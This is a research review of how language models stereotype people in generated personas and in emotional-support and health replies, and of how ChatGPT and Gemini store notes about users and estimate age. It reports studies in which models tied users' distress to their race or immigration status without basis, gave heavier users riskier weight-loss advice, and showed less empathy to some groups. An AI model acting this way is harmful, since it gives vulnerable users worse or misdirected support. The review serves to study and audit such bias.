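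The program could tell nearly every character from the default person. In the forum setting, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative characters, and lowest for men and women. Broad topics produced more caricature than specific ones, and the five topics with the most caricature included health and relationships, both common in emotional support. Caricature decreased when the researchers made the health topic more specific. A problem field that describes a particular quarrel may therefore make a simulated seeker less of a caricature, though the researchers did not test support conversations.

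A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. The female characters scored low, but one of them was delighted with her new vacuum cleaner. The results also come from GPT-4 as it was in 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful for checking newer models.

### How the wording of a card matters

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way a prompt describes a group changes the character a model produces. Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for people of 15 combinations of race and gender. The prompts indicated the group in a phrase ("a Hispanic woman"), in labelled fields, or through a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). They also varied in format, telling the model "You are…" or "Think of…", or presenting the details as interview answers.

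Characters from several groups kept repeating a few words specific to their group. Black characters talked about "resilience" and "strength", Middle Eastern characters about "faith", and nonbinary characters about "gender" and "identity". Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern characters fared worst overall.

Surnames and the interview format both reduced this repetition. The difference was sometimes large. When prompted in English to think of a Hispanic person, OLMo 2 32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in other languages. In the interview format, it wrote all of them in English.

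A typical persona card resembles the version with labelled fields. Compared with a plain phrase, labelled fields narrowed the gaps between groups in the number of stereotyped words, with clear effects on four of the five models. Surnames narrowed the gaps more, but they can also mislead a model. Given "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a surname the researchers had chosen as typical of Black Americans, one model created a history enthusiast from Paris.

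*VERA-MH* (2026), a mental health safety test for chatbots, uses 100 personas. Its designers left out race and kept the names from the model that plays the users, because they feared both would lead to stereotypes. This is safer when the test isn't about race, but it means the test can't show how a chatbot treats people of different races.

Simulated groups can also be too uniform. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities and concluded that models misrepresent groups and understate the variety within them. Lutz and colleagues found an extreme case in opinion surveys, where Llama 3.3 70B was good at finding a group's majority opinion but gave one answer a probability above 99.9% on 88% of occasions. If simulated seekers behaved the same way, a hundred from one group would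 nearly all respond like its most typical member.

### Accurate, but too cheerful

A kind stereotype can still misrepresent someone. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten caregivers and specialists to try Persona-L, the design tool that lets people talk to generated personas of people with Down syndrome. The participants created personas, chatted with one and pointed out anything that seemed stereotyped.

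Participants found much of the content accurate. One recognised a stepbrother's willingness to help with the cooking, and another thought the visual schedules and checklists were realistic. But the personas were too articulate and too happy. "Everything is just so pleasant and nobody would say this," one participant said, adding that this simplified the range of emotions people with Down syndrome have. If a persona simulated someone seeking support, constant cheerfulness would hide the distress that the chatbot is supposed to notice.

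The participants also stressed how much people with Down syndrome differ, with some holding conversations and others using one or two words at a time. A card that gives only the diagnosis therefore leaves out most of what describes the person, and the model fills in the rest with stereotypes. No people with Down syndrome took part in the study, so the judgements of accuracy are second-hand.

Persona-L also has an automatic detector that highlights stereotyped sentences. In the researchers' own test, it scored 99% on an accuracy measure for stereotypes about Down syndrome. However, the detector was trained on roughly 500 examples that GPT-4 had expanded from 30 seed sentences, and the test examples probably came from the same set. Caregivers who reviewed real output found subtle stereotypes the detector had missed and harmless sentences it had flagged.

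### From a personality score to an identity

Models also infer a person's group from their traits. This matters for cards with personality scores, such as those extracted from ESConv. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and had them invent a person to match each set. The researchers then changed the answers to maximise either neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel low, or psychoticism, the questionnaire's name for a tough-minded disregard for convention. These are the results for GPT-4o.

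| Questionnaire answers | Non-binary | LGBTQ+ | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.2% | 29.9% | 99.0% |
| Highest neuroticism | 39.7% | 40.4% | 98.6% |
| Highest psychoticism | 88.8% | 94.1% | 90.4% |

Nothing in the questionnaire concerns gender or sexuality. The change for neuroticism is smaller than for psychoticism but more relevant here, because an extractor may mistake a seeker's temporary distress for lasting neuroticism, and a second model could then infer a gender or sexual identity from that score. GPT-3.5 did not show this pattern. It described about nine in ten people as women and almost none as non-binary, whatever the answers.

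*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that the more of a persona's details a model wrote, the more skewed the simulated people's opinions became. Longer generated cards can therefore make a simulated population less realistic.

### Depression as a model imagines it

The study closest to emotional support is *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity* (Mori, Ignat and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-3 write 3,120 short blog posts, Reddit posts and remarks to a therapist as depressed people of different races and genders. They compared the sources of stress in these texts with a published analysis of 2,607 survey answers in which psychiatric patients described the biggest source of stress in their lives.

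Eight of GPT-3's eleven broad topics also appeared in the patients' answers, including work, money, family and health. In both sets of answers, health and relationship worries were more prominent among women. But some of the topic matches are weak. The keywords for GPT-3's family topic and the patients' family topic scored 0.78 on a similarity scale where two random sets of words score 0.75.

GPT-3 was less reliable on differences between groups. Money worries were more common among women in the patient data, but GPT-3 gave them more often to men. It also wrote about racism and police violence, especially for Black men, and about immigration for Hispanic people. These were not separate topics in the patients' answers. The troubles are real, and Mori and colleagues cite research that links hostile encounters with the police to depressed mood. The stereotype lies in how readily GPT-3 assigns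 them to these groups, so that a Black man who is depressed about his divorce would be harder to find among its characters than among real patients.

None of the generated texts mentioned suicide or self-harm, though real accounts of depression often do. Mori and colleagues suspect that restrictions on the model caused this. The study used a 2022 model and did not vary age, so it can't show whether current models portray older people as lonely and teenagers as stressed about exams.

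A model can also apply such associations when it reads about someone else's distress. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), researchers altered a model's internal numbers so that it processed hospital notes as if the patient were Black or white. The model judged Black patients to be at higher risk of depression than white patients.

### "But the guess is usually right"

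One defence of these guesses is that group averages are informative. If most nurses are women, a model that assumes a nurse is a woman will usually be right, and a chatbot that doesn't use this average ignores useful information.

The problem is which users the mistakes affect. Suppose 100 nurses, 88 women and 12 men, each have ten conversations with a support service that makes a new card each time. The table compares a model that always enters "female" with one that gets the gender wrong at random 12% of the time.

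| | Wrong cards out of 1,000 | Wrong cards per woman | Wrong cards per man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always enters "female" | 120 | 0 | 10 |
| Random mistakes | 120 | 1.2 on average | 1.2 on average |
| Leaves gender blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both models are 88% accurate. When mistakes are random, anyone can get a wrong card, but when the model relies on the stereotype, all the wrong cards go to men, and every man gets one. Developers can't tell these cases apart from average accuracy, so they need to check accuracy separately for people who don't fit the stereotype.

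*PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested how well leading models picked up users' preferences from earlier conversations. The models were right 48.9% of the time when the preferences fitted a stereotype, 41.6% when they were neutral and 33.0% when they went against one. Users in the last group had given the models evidence about themselves, but the models still seem to have relied partly on what similar people usually like.

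Guessing is easier to defend when the guess is easy to correct and nobody can ask the user. In a support conversation, the chatbot usually can ask, and often it doesn't need to know. Advice about coping with night shifts, for example, rarely depends on gender. A persona card also tends to drop the uncertainty that made the guess reasonable, so that "88% likely to be a woman" becomes "female".

Averages are much more useful for designing a set of simulated seekers. If 12% of nurses are men, 12 of 100 simulated nurses should be men. A model that writes each card separately and picks the most likely gender every time would produce 100 women. *VERA-MH* avoided this by fixing the proportions for suicide risk in advance and assigning other characteristics at random. Random assignment removes real-life links, such as those between money problems and isolation, but it stops the model from pairing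 certain kinds of people with certain problems.

### Prejudice that a chatbot remembers

A chatbot with long-term memory may also pick up stereotypes from its users. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 exchanges between a user and a chatbot that stored each one. The user asked ordinary test questions, but another model rewrote up to 30% of them to include a prejudiced remark. In some of these remarks, the user blamed a personal setback on a group of people. Seekers venting about a boss or a neighbour may say similar things.

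Every 20 exchanges, the researchers had the chatbot make decisions, such as predicting salaries, about imaginary people who differed only in their group. They measured the spread of the average scores, out of 100, across groups. A fair chatbot would have a spread of zero.

When 30% of the questions were prejudiced, DeepSeek-V3.1's spread grew by 1.7 to 5.7 points over 80 exchanges, depending on the memory system. The spread changed little for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It also changed little for the small Llama 3.2 3B, probably because that model made less use of what was in its memory.

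When the remarks concerned only one kind of group, bias about other kinds also increased in 70% of the comparisons. For example, remarks about poor people being unreliable often coincided with lower scores for racial minorities. But bias decreased in many of the remaining comparisons, and remarks about older people tended to reduce other biases.

The experiment shows that a stored remark can influence later judgements on unrelated matters, and a stereotyped entry on a card could do the same. It doesn't show that a model's own guesses about a seeker grow stronger over time, because the prejudice came from the user and the decisions concerned other people.

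A general instruction to stay neutral helped only a little in some set-ups. Ma and colleagues had more success with a separate model that checked memories for prejudice and labelled what it found. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the checker, the growth in bias fell by 43% to 55%. With Llama 3.2 3B, the results were mixed, and in some set-ups bias grew more than it had without labels.

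## Does the same trouble get different support when the card names a different identity?

Researchers answer this question with a swap test. They keep the seeker's trouble word for word the same, change the identity attached to it and compare the replies. With the lonely student's card, they might enter "male" under gender in one run and "female" in another, leaving the lockdown and the roommate alone. They score both replies, for empathy say, and average the difference over many troubles:

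gap = average of [score with identity A − score with identity B]

A gap can also come from chance, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that prioritise emergency patients, therefore measures how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. It also changes gender and first name separately, so that an effect of the name "Keisha" isn't mistaken for an effect of gender. An average can also hide differences, because the average gap can be zero when half the women get better replies than the men and half get worse ones.

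### Rich and poor versions of the same user

*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL 2026, a leading language technology conference) reports a large swap test on 15 models that had a user profile in memory. Fang and colleagues wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of 30 characters from Persona Hub. For example, the advantaged version of one historian holds an endowed chair at an Ivy League university and collects antique maps, while the disadvantaged version teaches at three community colleges and sells blood plasma to pay for library loans.

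The models then took the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, which has 42 short scenarios with one correct answer each. In one, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to pick the emotion he most likely feels (joy). Kevin isn't the user, so the user's wealth shouldn't matter. As a precaution, Fang and colleagues asked online workers whether people from different backgrounds would answer differently, and dropped the nine questions where at least 20% of the judgements were yes, leaving 33. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

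| Model | No profile | Advantaged profile | Disadvantaged profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

There were 33 questions, so each is worth about three points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 30 right without a profile, an average of 26.4 with an advantaged profile and 25.5 with a disadvantaged one. Adding either kind of profile therefore lowered its score by about four questions, and the difference between the two kinds was less than one question. Llama 3.2 90B's score fell by nearly seven questions with advantaged profiles and by less than one more with disadvantaged ones.

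Six models were significantly more accurate with advantaged profiles, by 1.3 to 5.2 points. Qwen2.5 7B had the largest gap, but in the opposite direction, scoring 6.9 points higher for disadvantaged users. That gap shrinks to 0.6 points on the full 42 questions, so it depends on which nine are left out.

Some of the published scores are inconsistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score without a profile, 69.05%, is impossible on 33 questions but matches 29 out of 42, and the appendix lists the same figure among the results for all 42 questions. The model's fall to 67.5% and 67.9% with profiles therefore seems to compare two different sets of questions. On all 42, it fell to 57.9% and 59.1%. Llama 4 Maverick's 78.55% is impossible on either 33 or 42 questions. The appendix gives it 73.8% on the full test, so 78.55% may be a misprint for 78.79%, which is 26 out of 33. Ministral 8B is listed as getting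 24 of the 33 questions right but only 21 of all 42, which is impossible if both figures come from the same answers.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results hold up better. Across all 42 questions, it scored 81.0% without a profile, 73.4% with advantaged profiles and 69.9% with disadvantaged ones.

### Prejudice or distraction?

The large drop may have little to do with identity, since extra text can evidently lower scores a lot without naming anyone's race or income. Fang and colleagues also put unrelated text in front of the questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell to 52.9% after an irrelevant question and answer, which it had been told to ignore, and to 43.6% after somebody else's conversation. Both scores are lower than any it got with a user profile. GPT-OSS 20B, which had improved with profiles, fell to 41.2% and 44.0% respectively.

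Distraction doesn't explain the smaller gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users as easily, because both had profiles. Fang and colleagues found that differences in the profiles' tone, length and readability didn't account for this gap in the three models they checked.

They then tested which details mattered, using 81 short profiles that combined three ages, three genders, three religions and three races. Most effects were small and varied by model. Mistral Large V2 was 6.1 percentage points less accurate for Muslim users than for Christian ones. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was 4.7 points less accurate for users over 65 than for middle-aged ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, was 2.0 points more accurate for the older group.

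The second test is closer to emotional support. Fang and colleagues rewrote 44 situations as requests, such as "I'm feeling anxious about my upcoming presentation. What should I do?", and had models choose from four reactions that experts had ranked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.10 lower for women than for men, and 0.04 lower in its reasoning mode. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher for women. The paper describes both a right-or-wrong score and a four-point scale for this test, so 0.10 could mean ten percentage points or a tenth of a point on the scale.

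Several of the smaller effects could be due to chance. The paper labels its error margins as 95% intervals, but they extend only about 1.28 standard errors each way, which makes them 80% intervals.

Fang and colleagues added income, education and disability to ten profiles, tested three models, and found that none of these details had a significant effect. This is surprising, because money and education account for much of the difference between the two historians, and Llama 4 Maverick, one of the three models, had a gap of five points between advantaged and disadvantaged users. A page describing hardship may affect a model more than a single line about income, or ten profiles may have been too few to detect the difference.

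Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models, so the scores don't show how a current chatbot would behave. The design is still useful, as is the warning that a profile can make a model worse at an unrelated task.

### Training a model to ignore the profile

Fang and colleagues tried to fix the problem with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. They attached random profiles to general questions that weren't about emotions and whose answers didn't depend on the user. In each pair, the preferred answer was correct and uninfluenced by the profile, and the rejected answer was wrong. About 500 pairs were enough to change two small models.

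| Measure | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional understanding, with profiles | 53.3% → 63.7% | 59.1% → 60.3% |
| Advantage for privileged users, in points | 5.5 → −2.3 | 1.7 → 0.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.7% → 62.4% | 59.6% → 66.4% |
| Following instructions | 59.5% → 55.4% | 60.9% → 58.8% |

Both models became fairer and more accurate but worse at following instructions. Gemma's remaining gap favours disadvantaged users and amounts to less than one question.

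These gains may not have come from learning to ignore profiles. Every preferred answer was also correct and every rejected one incorrect, so the models may have learned to answer better in general, which would explain the rise in general knowledge. Training on the same pairs without profiles would have distinguished the two explanations. Fang and colleagues had also removed every question where the profile could legitimately change the answer. A support chatbot trained this way might ignore a card when it matters, which they didn't test.

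### Equal warmth, different explanations

*Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of support itself rather than of answers to an emotion quiz. It added a race and gender to 11 Reddit posts that contained no clue to either. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-4's replies averaged between 0.47 and 0.55 for empathy, depending on the identity. The averages for online workers' replies to the same posts varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54.

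Gabriel and colleagues then had GPT-4 guess the race of people who had written real posts and reply to them. Replies to writers it took to be Black were 2% to 15% less empathetic than replies to those it took to be white or couldn't place. There were no such differences by gender or age. Unlike a swap test, this comparison can't isolate the effect of perceived race, because people whom GPT-4 classified differently may also have had different troubles or written about them differently. Instructing GPT-4 to take the writer's demographics into account removed the significant differences, but the results for two other models were mixed. The GPT-4 results are from its 2023 version, which is long out of date.

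Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, ran a much larger swap test that included some newer models. They took 1,307 social media posts about distress, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, none of which mentioned the writer's identity, and added one sentence to the start of each, such as "I'm Black", "I'm straight" or "I'm a teacher". Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5 9B, answered every version.

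The models treated everyone much the same on the usual safety measures. Within each model, rates of recognising suicide risk and offering crisis contacts differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. No model refused to engage with marginalised writers more often than with majority writers.

The replies differed in how they explained the distress. One writer had recently had surgery and was worried about rent and a relationship. When the card described the writer as white, the reply mentioned "financial worries". When it described the writer as an immigrant, the same model instead mentioned "your immigration status", although the post contained nothing about it. For another writer, "shame about your emotions" became "shame about your bisexuality".

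The table shows the share of replies that blamed the writer's distress on their identity, averaged over the six models.

| Reddit posts | Majority identities | Marginalised identities | Immigrants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, no suicidal content | 0.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |

The averages hide large differences between models. In a second collection of posts, about self-harm, 34% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's replies to immigrants attributed the distress to immigration, while Phi-4-mini's replies almost never attributed distress to anyone's identity. Immigrants were also among the least likely to benefit from disclosing their identity. Fewer than 3% of replies to them included a resource for their group, compared with 15% to 28% of replies to LGBTQ+ writers.

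A language model, GPT-5-nano, labelled the replies, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 49 of 50. The main weakness is the inserted sentence, because someone who opens a message with "I'm an immigrant" may seem to be hinting that their identity matters, and a model could respond to that hint. An identity listed on a persona card can give the same impression.

Goel and colleagues also tried a longer prompt, written with a clinician, with instructions for assessing risk and acknowledging what the writer had disclosed. It cut the unsupported explanations to 0.3% of replies for suicidal posts and 0.8% for the self-harm collection. It also made the models less likely to engage with identity at all, so some useful references probably disappeared too.

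### Who gets careful advice about food?

Several researchers have used eating disorders for swap tests because doctors tend to picture the patient as a thin, white, well-off girl. Schnepper (2025), in *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, used 30 published case descriptions, each in four versions that varied the genders of the patient and their partner. ChatGPT-4 estimated the patients' answers to two questionnaires. It rated men's mental quality of life at 12.8 out of 100 and women's at 15.1, with no difference by sexual orientation. The gap is just below the three points that researchers regard as the smallest clinically important difference. Real patients score about 20 points higher, so ChatGPT-4's underestimate for both genders was a much bigger error than its gender bias. Its symptom ratings didn't differ by gender, but they were so close to the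 maximum that there was little room for a difference.

The study also shows that it can be hard to change a persona's gender without changing anything else. Details such as menstrual cycles and height had to be removed, because a man couldn't have menstrual cycles and would have been implausibly short at the woman's height.

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 short case descriptions, half of them clear cases of anorexia and half ambiguous. Ten models diagnosed anorexia in nearly all the clear cases, regardless of the patient's identity. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 24.8% of white patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino patients. If identity matters most when there is little information, a support chatbot is more likely to show this kind of bias when it replies to a short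 first message than when it has a full clinical history.

However, these effects are suspiciously large. The ten models never diagnosed depression in 720 answers about white women, but diagnosed it in about half of those about white men. Such an all-or-nothing result from ten quite different models is a reason to check whether the clinical wording was identical across groups. Most of the models also date from 2024 or earlier.

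In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested advice instead of diagnosis, using newer models (Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6 27B). They put short user bios in front of 97 real questions from an online eating disorder community. The bios varied gender, race and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height), two at a time. Another model, Claude, rated each reply for seven kinds of harm, giving 2 points for low risk, 1 for medium and 0 for high. The safety score is the total as a percentage of the maximum of 14.

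Women got safer replies than men, and white users got safer replies than Black or Asian users, mostly by less than five points. Body size mattered far more. Replies to users with a low BMI scored about 15 points higher for safety than replies to users with a high BMI in Gemma and GLM, and 25 points higher in Qwen. Heavier users who asked the same question were more likely to get risky weight-loss advice.

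Claude could read the bios while it rated the replies, so its own assumptions may have affected the scores. If it also treated thin users as more vulnerable, it would probably have rated risky advice to them more harshly, and the true gap would be larger. In a check on 30 questions, a clinician gave the same rating as Claude 74% of the time. When they disagreed, Claude usually rated the risk lower.

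### One label at a time can mislead

Most swap tests change one or two details, but a persona card combines several. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, gave four models 300 real accounts of emotional experiences along with 315 combinations of age, gender and culture. When Llama 3 70B was told only that the user was 55 or older, its score for exploring the user's feelings fell by 0.67 on a 0-to-2 scale. When it was also given other details, the effect of age almost disappeared. A swap test that changes only age could therefore find a bias that doesn't appear with a fuller card, and could miss others that do.

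How the identity is signalled also matters. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of signalling race and gender: a first name, a dialect (for race only), an earlier conversation, or a stored note such as "User is a Black male". Three models, including GPT-5.2, then answered questions about health, salaries and the law. The researchers measured how much each cue changed a model's answers compared with no cue, and correlated these changes between cues.

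The shifts for Black and white users correlated at 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, but shifts for the same group correlated at only 0.66 when the type of cue differed. So how a user's race came up had more influence than which race it was. Some comparisons changed direction depending on the cue. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, certain cues made Black users more likely than white users to be told that the law was on their side, and others made them less likely.

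The stored note, which most resembles a persona card, separated Black and white users more than names did. The correlation between the two groups was 0.89 with the note and 0.99 with names. A chatbot that passes a test that swaps only names could therefore still treat people differently when a card states their race.

### When is a difference warranted?

Some differences between replies are appropriate. If a 15-year-old and a 35-year-old both want to move out after a row with their parents, they have different legal rights and need different help, so a chatbot that gave them the same reply would serve one of them badly. Researchers therefore need a way to tell adaptation from bias, and the studies above use several.

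Fang et al. and Tonneau et al. avoid the problem by asking only questions whose answer can't depend on identity. Tonneau et al.'s salary questions, for example, include the job, the city and the applicant's experience, so a different figure for a woman is an error. This makes bias easy to recognise but excludes much of emotional support, where identity can matter.

Goel and colleagues look instead at whether the seeker's own words support the connection. A reply about immigration is responsive when an immigrant writes about a visa, but it is a guess when they write about surgery and rent. The best objection is that discrimination does contribute to distress and people don't always name it, so a reply that names it first might make someone feel understood. Goel and colleagues accept this, and point out that their test can't show whether an unsupported explanation was false or harmful. A chatbot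 can avoid the dilemma by asking, for instance, whether being new to the country has made things harder, which leaves the explanation to the seeker.

Malik and colleagues compared the models' responses with research on how emotions differ between real groups. They found a broad match, with exceptions such as users from Confucian cultures, towards whom the models showed less empathy. A match is weak evidence that a reply was appropriate, because we can infer little about the person writing from their group's average.

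For safety, it makes more sense to require the same level of protection for everyone and let the replies differ. In Wang and colleagues' test, mentioning an eating disorder in the bio raised safety scores by 10 to 14 points, and few people would call that bias. The effect of BMI is harder to classify. The bios gave a goal BMI as well as a current one, and a very low goal can itself be a symptom, so some extra caution towards those users was reasonable. But every question came from a community for people with eating disorders, and many contained its slang, which should have been reason enough for caution with heavier users too.

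A fair test of a support chatbot would need some pairs where the identity should change the advice and some where it shouldn't. A model that ignored the card would do well on the second kind but fail the first.

### If the identity on the card is also wrong

Models often get a user's identity wrong, and the identity they are given can change their replies. Researchers have measured each of these separately, but none of the swap tests above put a wrong identity on a real seeker's card and measured the effect on the seeker. Any claim about that effect is therefore an inference from the separate findings.

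If a model is biased, a wrong card entry extends the bias to people outside the group. A chatbot could tell someone with money worries that their immigration status is the cause because their card wrongly says "immigrant". If the card had the same effect as Goel and colleagues' opening sentence, this would happen in about one in seven replies to posts about distress without suicidal content. This estimate is rough because Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest that a stored note and a user's own statement can have different effects. A wrong entry could also help someone, for example if it leads a chatbot to take a man with an eating disorder for a woman and answer more carefully.

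A wrong entry on a persona card can do more damage when the chatbot adapts well. If the card records a 15-year-old as an adult, a chatbot that adapts well to age will recommend looking for a flat, while one that ignores age might suggest talking to a trusted relative, which would suit a teenager or an adult. Training a model to be fair between groups doesn't help here, because the model is already responding appropriately to the adult described on the card.

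Leaving a field blank is usually safe for race or gender but riskier for signs of an eating disorder or suicidal thoughts, because Wang and colleagues' models were less careful when nobody had stated the danger explicitly. If a seeker's messages hint at either, the chatbot should ask about it before giving advice.

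## What do chatbots in public use infer about their users, and can users correct it?

ChatGPT keeps notes on the lives of many of its users, which it uses to personalise replies, and an estimate of whether they are under 18. Both resemble parts of a persona card. Google's Gemini can also draw on a user's email, photos and searches. Users write some of these records and can edit them, but software produces the rest, which are harder to correct.

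### Notes that users write and notes that software writes

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explain what users can see and change. The table also covers ChatGPT's age category and Gemini's Personal Intelligence, which uses data from other Google apps.

| Record | Who produces it | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT custom instructions | The user | Write their own |
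| ChatGPT saved memories | ChatGPT, sometimes at the user's request | Read, correct or delete each one |
| ChatGPT memory summary | ChatGPT, from past chats and other sources | Read an overview, enter corrections or ask ChatGPT not to mention something |
| ChatGPT age category | The user, a prediction model or an identity check | See the category, but not edit it |
| Gemini saved info | The user | Read, edit or delete each entry |
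| Gemini Personal Intelligence | Gemini, from connected apps | Disconnect apps, delete chats or switch it off for one chat |

OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that in 2024 ChatGPT mostly saved a memory after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. Now a background process goes through past chats and keeps rewriting a summary, which can include things the user never asked it to remember.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it can be to trace a detail about a user to its source. ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore for a user who likes wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and quiet dinners. It advises against food halls on the first night "because you dislike cramped solo seating". The user may well have said so in an earlier chat, but the example doesn't show them saying it.

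Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports OpenAI's internal test results. Between 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT's score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, for following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and for staying accurate over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. These tests measure whether ChatGPT uses what it should know. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a figure for how often the memory summary contains something false about the user, a kind of error that memory researchers have found building up in stored profiles.

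If the summary wrongly calls the night-shift worker from earlier a nurse, the worker can type in a correction or select "Don't mention this again", though the second option leaves the source in place. To remove a detail completely, they have to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, the chats and any files or connected apps that contain it. If they switch memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may make new notes from the old chats, so the same mistake could come back. The summary doesn't include everything ChatGPT can use, so some mistakes may never appear in it.

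Gemini raises a different problem because it may use information that the user never told it. Google says that Personal Intelligence can draw on Gmail, Google Photos, Search and YouTube to personalise replies with insights about users, their relationships and the people in their lives. Someone who asks for help with loneliness could therefore get a reply shaped by an old email about a breakup. At launch, the feature was available only to adults in the United States who had a paid plan and opted in. To make Gemini forget a detail, users must delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app it came from.

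### How ChatGPT estimates age

Age prediction is a demographic guess that immediately affects which version of ChatGPT a user gets. When it launched in January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) listed the signals it uses: how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and the age the user has given. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page, adds the general topics of conversation. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much each signal counts or how sure the model must be, but it says it uses the safer version when it is unsure.

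Since August 2026, that version has been called ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it reduces harmful content, avoids romantic language, reminds users to take breaks and should not encourage emotional dependence. The rule about relationships matters most for emotional support. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, quotes OpenAI's head of youth and families as saying that the model "shouldn't call itself a friend". Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set quiet hours, manage some memory settings and receive alerts in certain high-risk situations, but they can't read the conversations.

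An adult can't leave the teen version by stating a date of birth, because OpenAI's age prediction can override it. They have to verify their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, so the correction may itself be an estimate, based on the person's face. Once Persona has verified someone's age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

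In January, OpenAI promised that adults misjudged as teens would "always" have a quick way to restore full access. Under its current instructions, adults can verify their age at any time if a new prediction has moved them into the teen version, but in other situations whether they can verify it depends on the account. Users can also object by email to the use of their data for age prediction.

If ChatGPT starts treating a minor as an adult, the minor can select "I'm under 18" and go through the same check. OpenAI doesn't let parents do this for them, so the correction depends on a teenager asking for more restrictions.

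### How often is the age wrong?

OpenAI acknowledges in its announcements and help page that the system makes mistakes, but gives no error rate. The only available figure is from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised by Sherwood News, which said the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The report was about a planned adult mode, which OpenAI then delayed. There is no figure for adults mistaken for minors, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults who had experienced this.

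The missing figure matters because most users are adults. For example, if 100 of 1,000 accounts registered to adults belong to minors, and the system misses 12% of those minors, it moves 88 to the teen version. The table shows what happens to the other 900 users, who are adults, at three made-up error rates.

| Adults mistaken for minors | Adults in the teen version | Adults' share of everyone moved there |
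|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 9% |
| 5% | 45 | 34% |
| 10% | 90 | 51% |

At the highest rate, more than half of the users the system moves would be adults, even though it classifies about 90% of all accounts correctly.

An outside test suggests that it can also miss minors much more often than 12% of the time. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates technology for families, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then posed as young teenagers. Over seven days they sent roughly 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent to drive them. They also told ChatGPT outright that they were 13. It never moved any account to the teen version.

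If the test used only three accounts and each had a 12% chance of being missed, the system would miss all three about once in 600 attempts. But adults were using these accounts, and the accounts were new, which matters because account age is one of the signals. The 12% may describe accounts with months of history. The test therefore doesn't give a general error rate, but it shows that a new user can go a week without the teen protections despite openly saying they are 13.

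ChatGPT used what the testers told it and correctly treated them as 13 in its replies, but their accounts stayed in the adult category. A correct detail in the conversation doesn't necessarily reach the part of the product that acts on it. Common Sense Media warns that parents who see such replies may wrongly assume that the protections are on.

### Child safety against privacy

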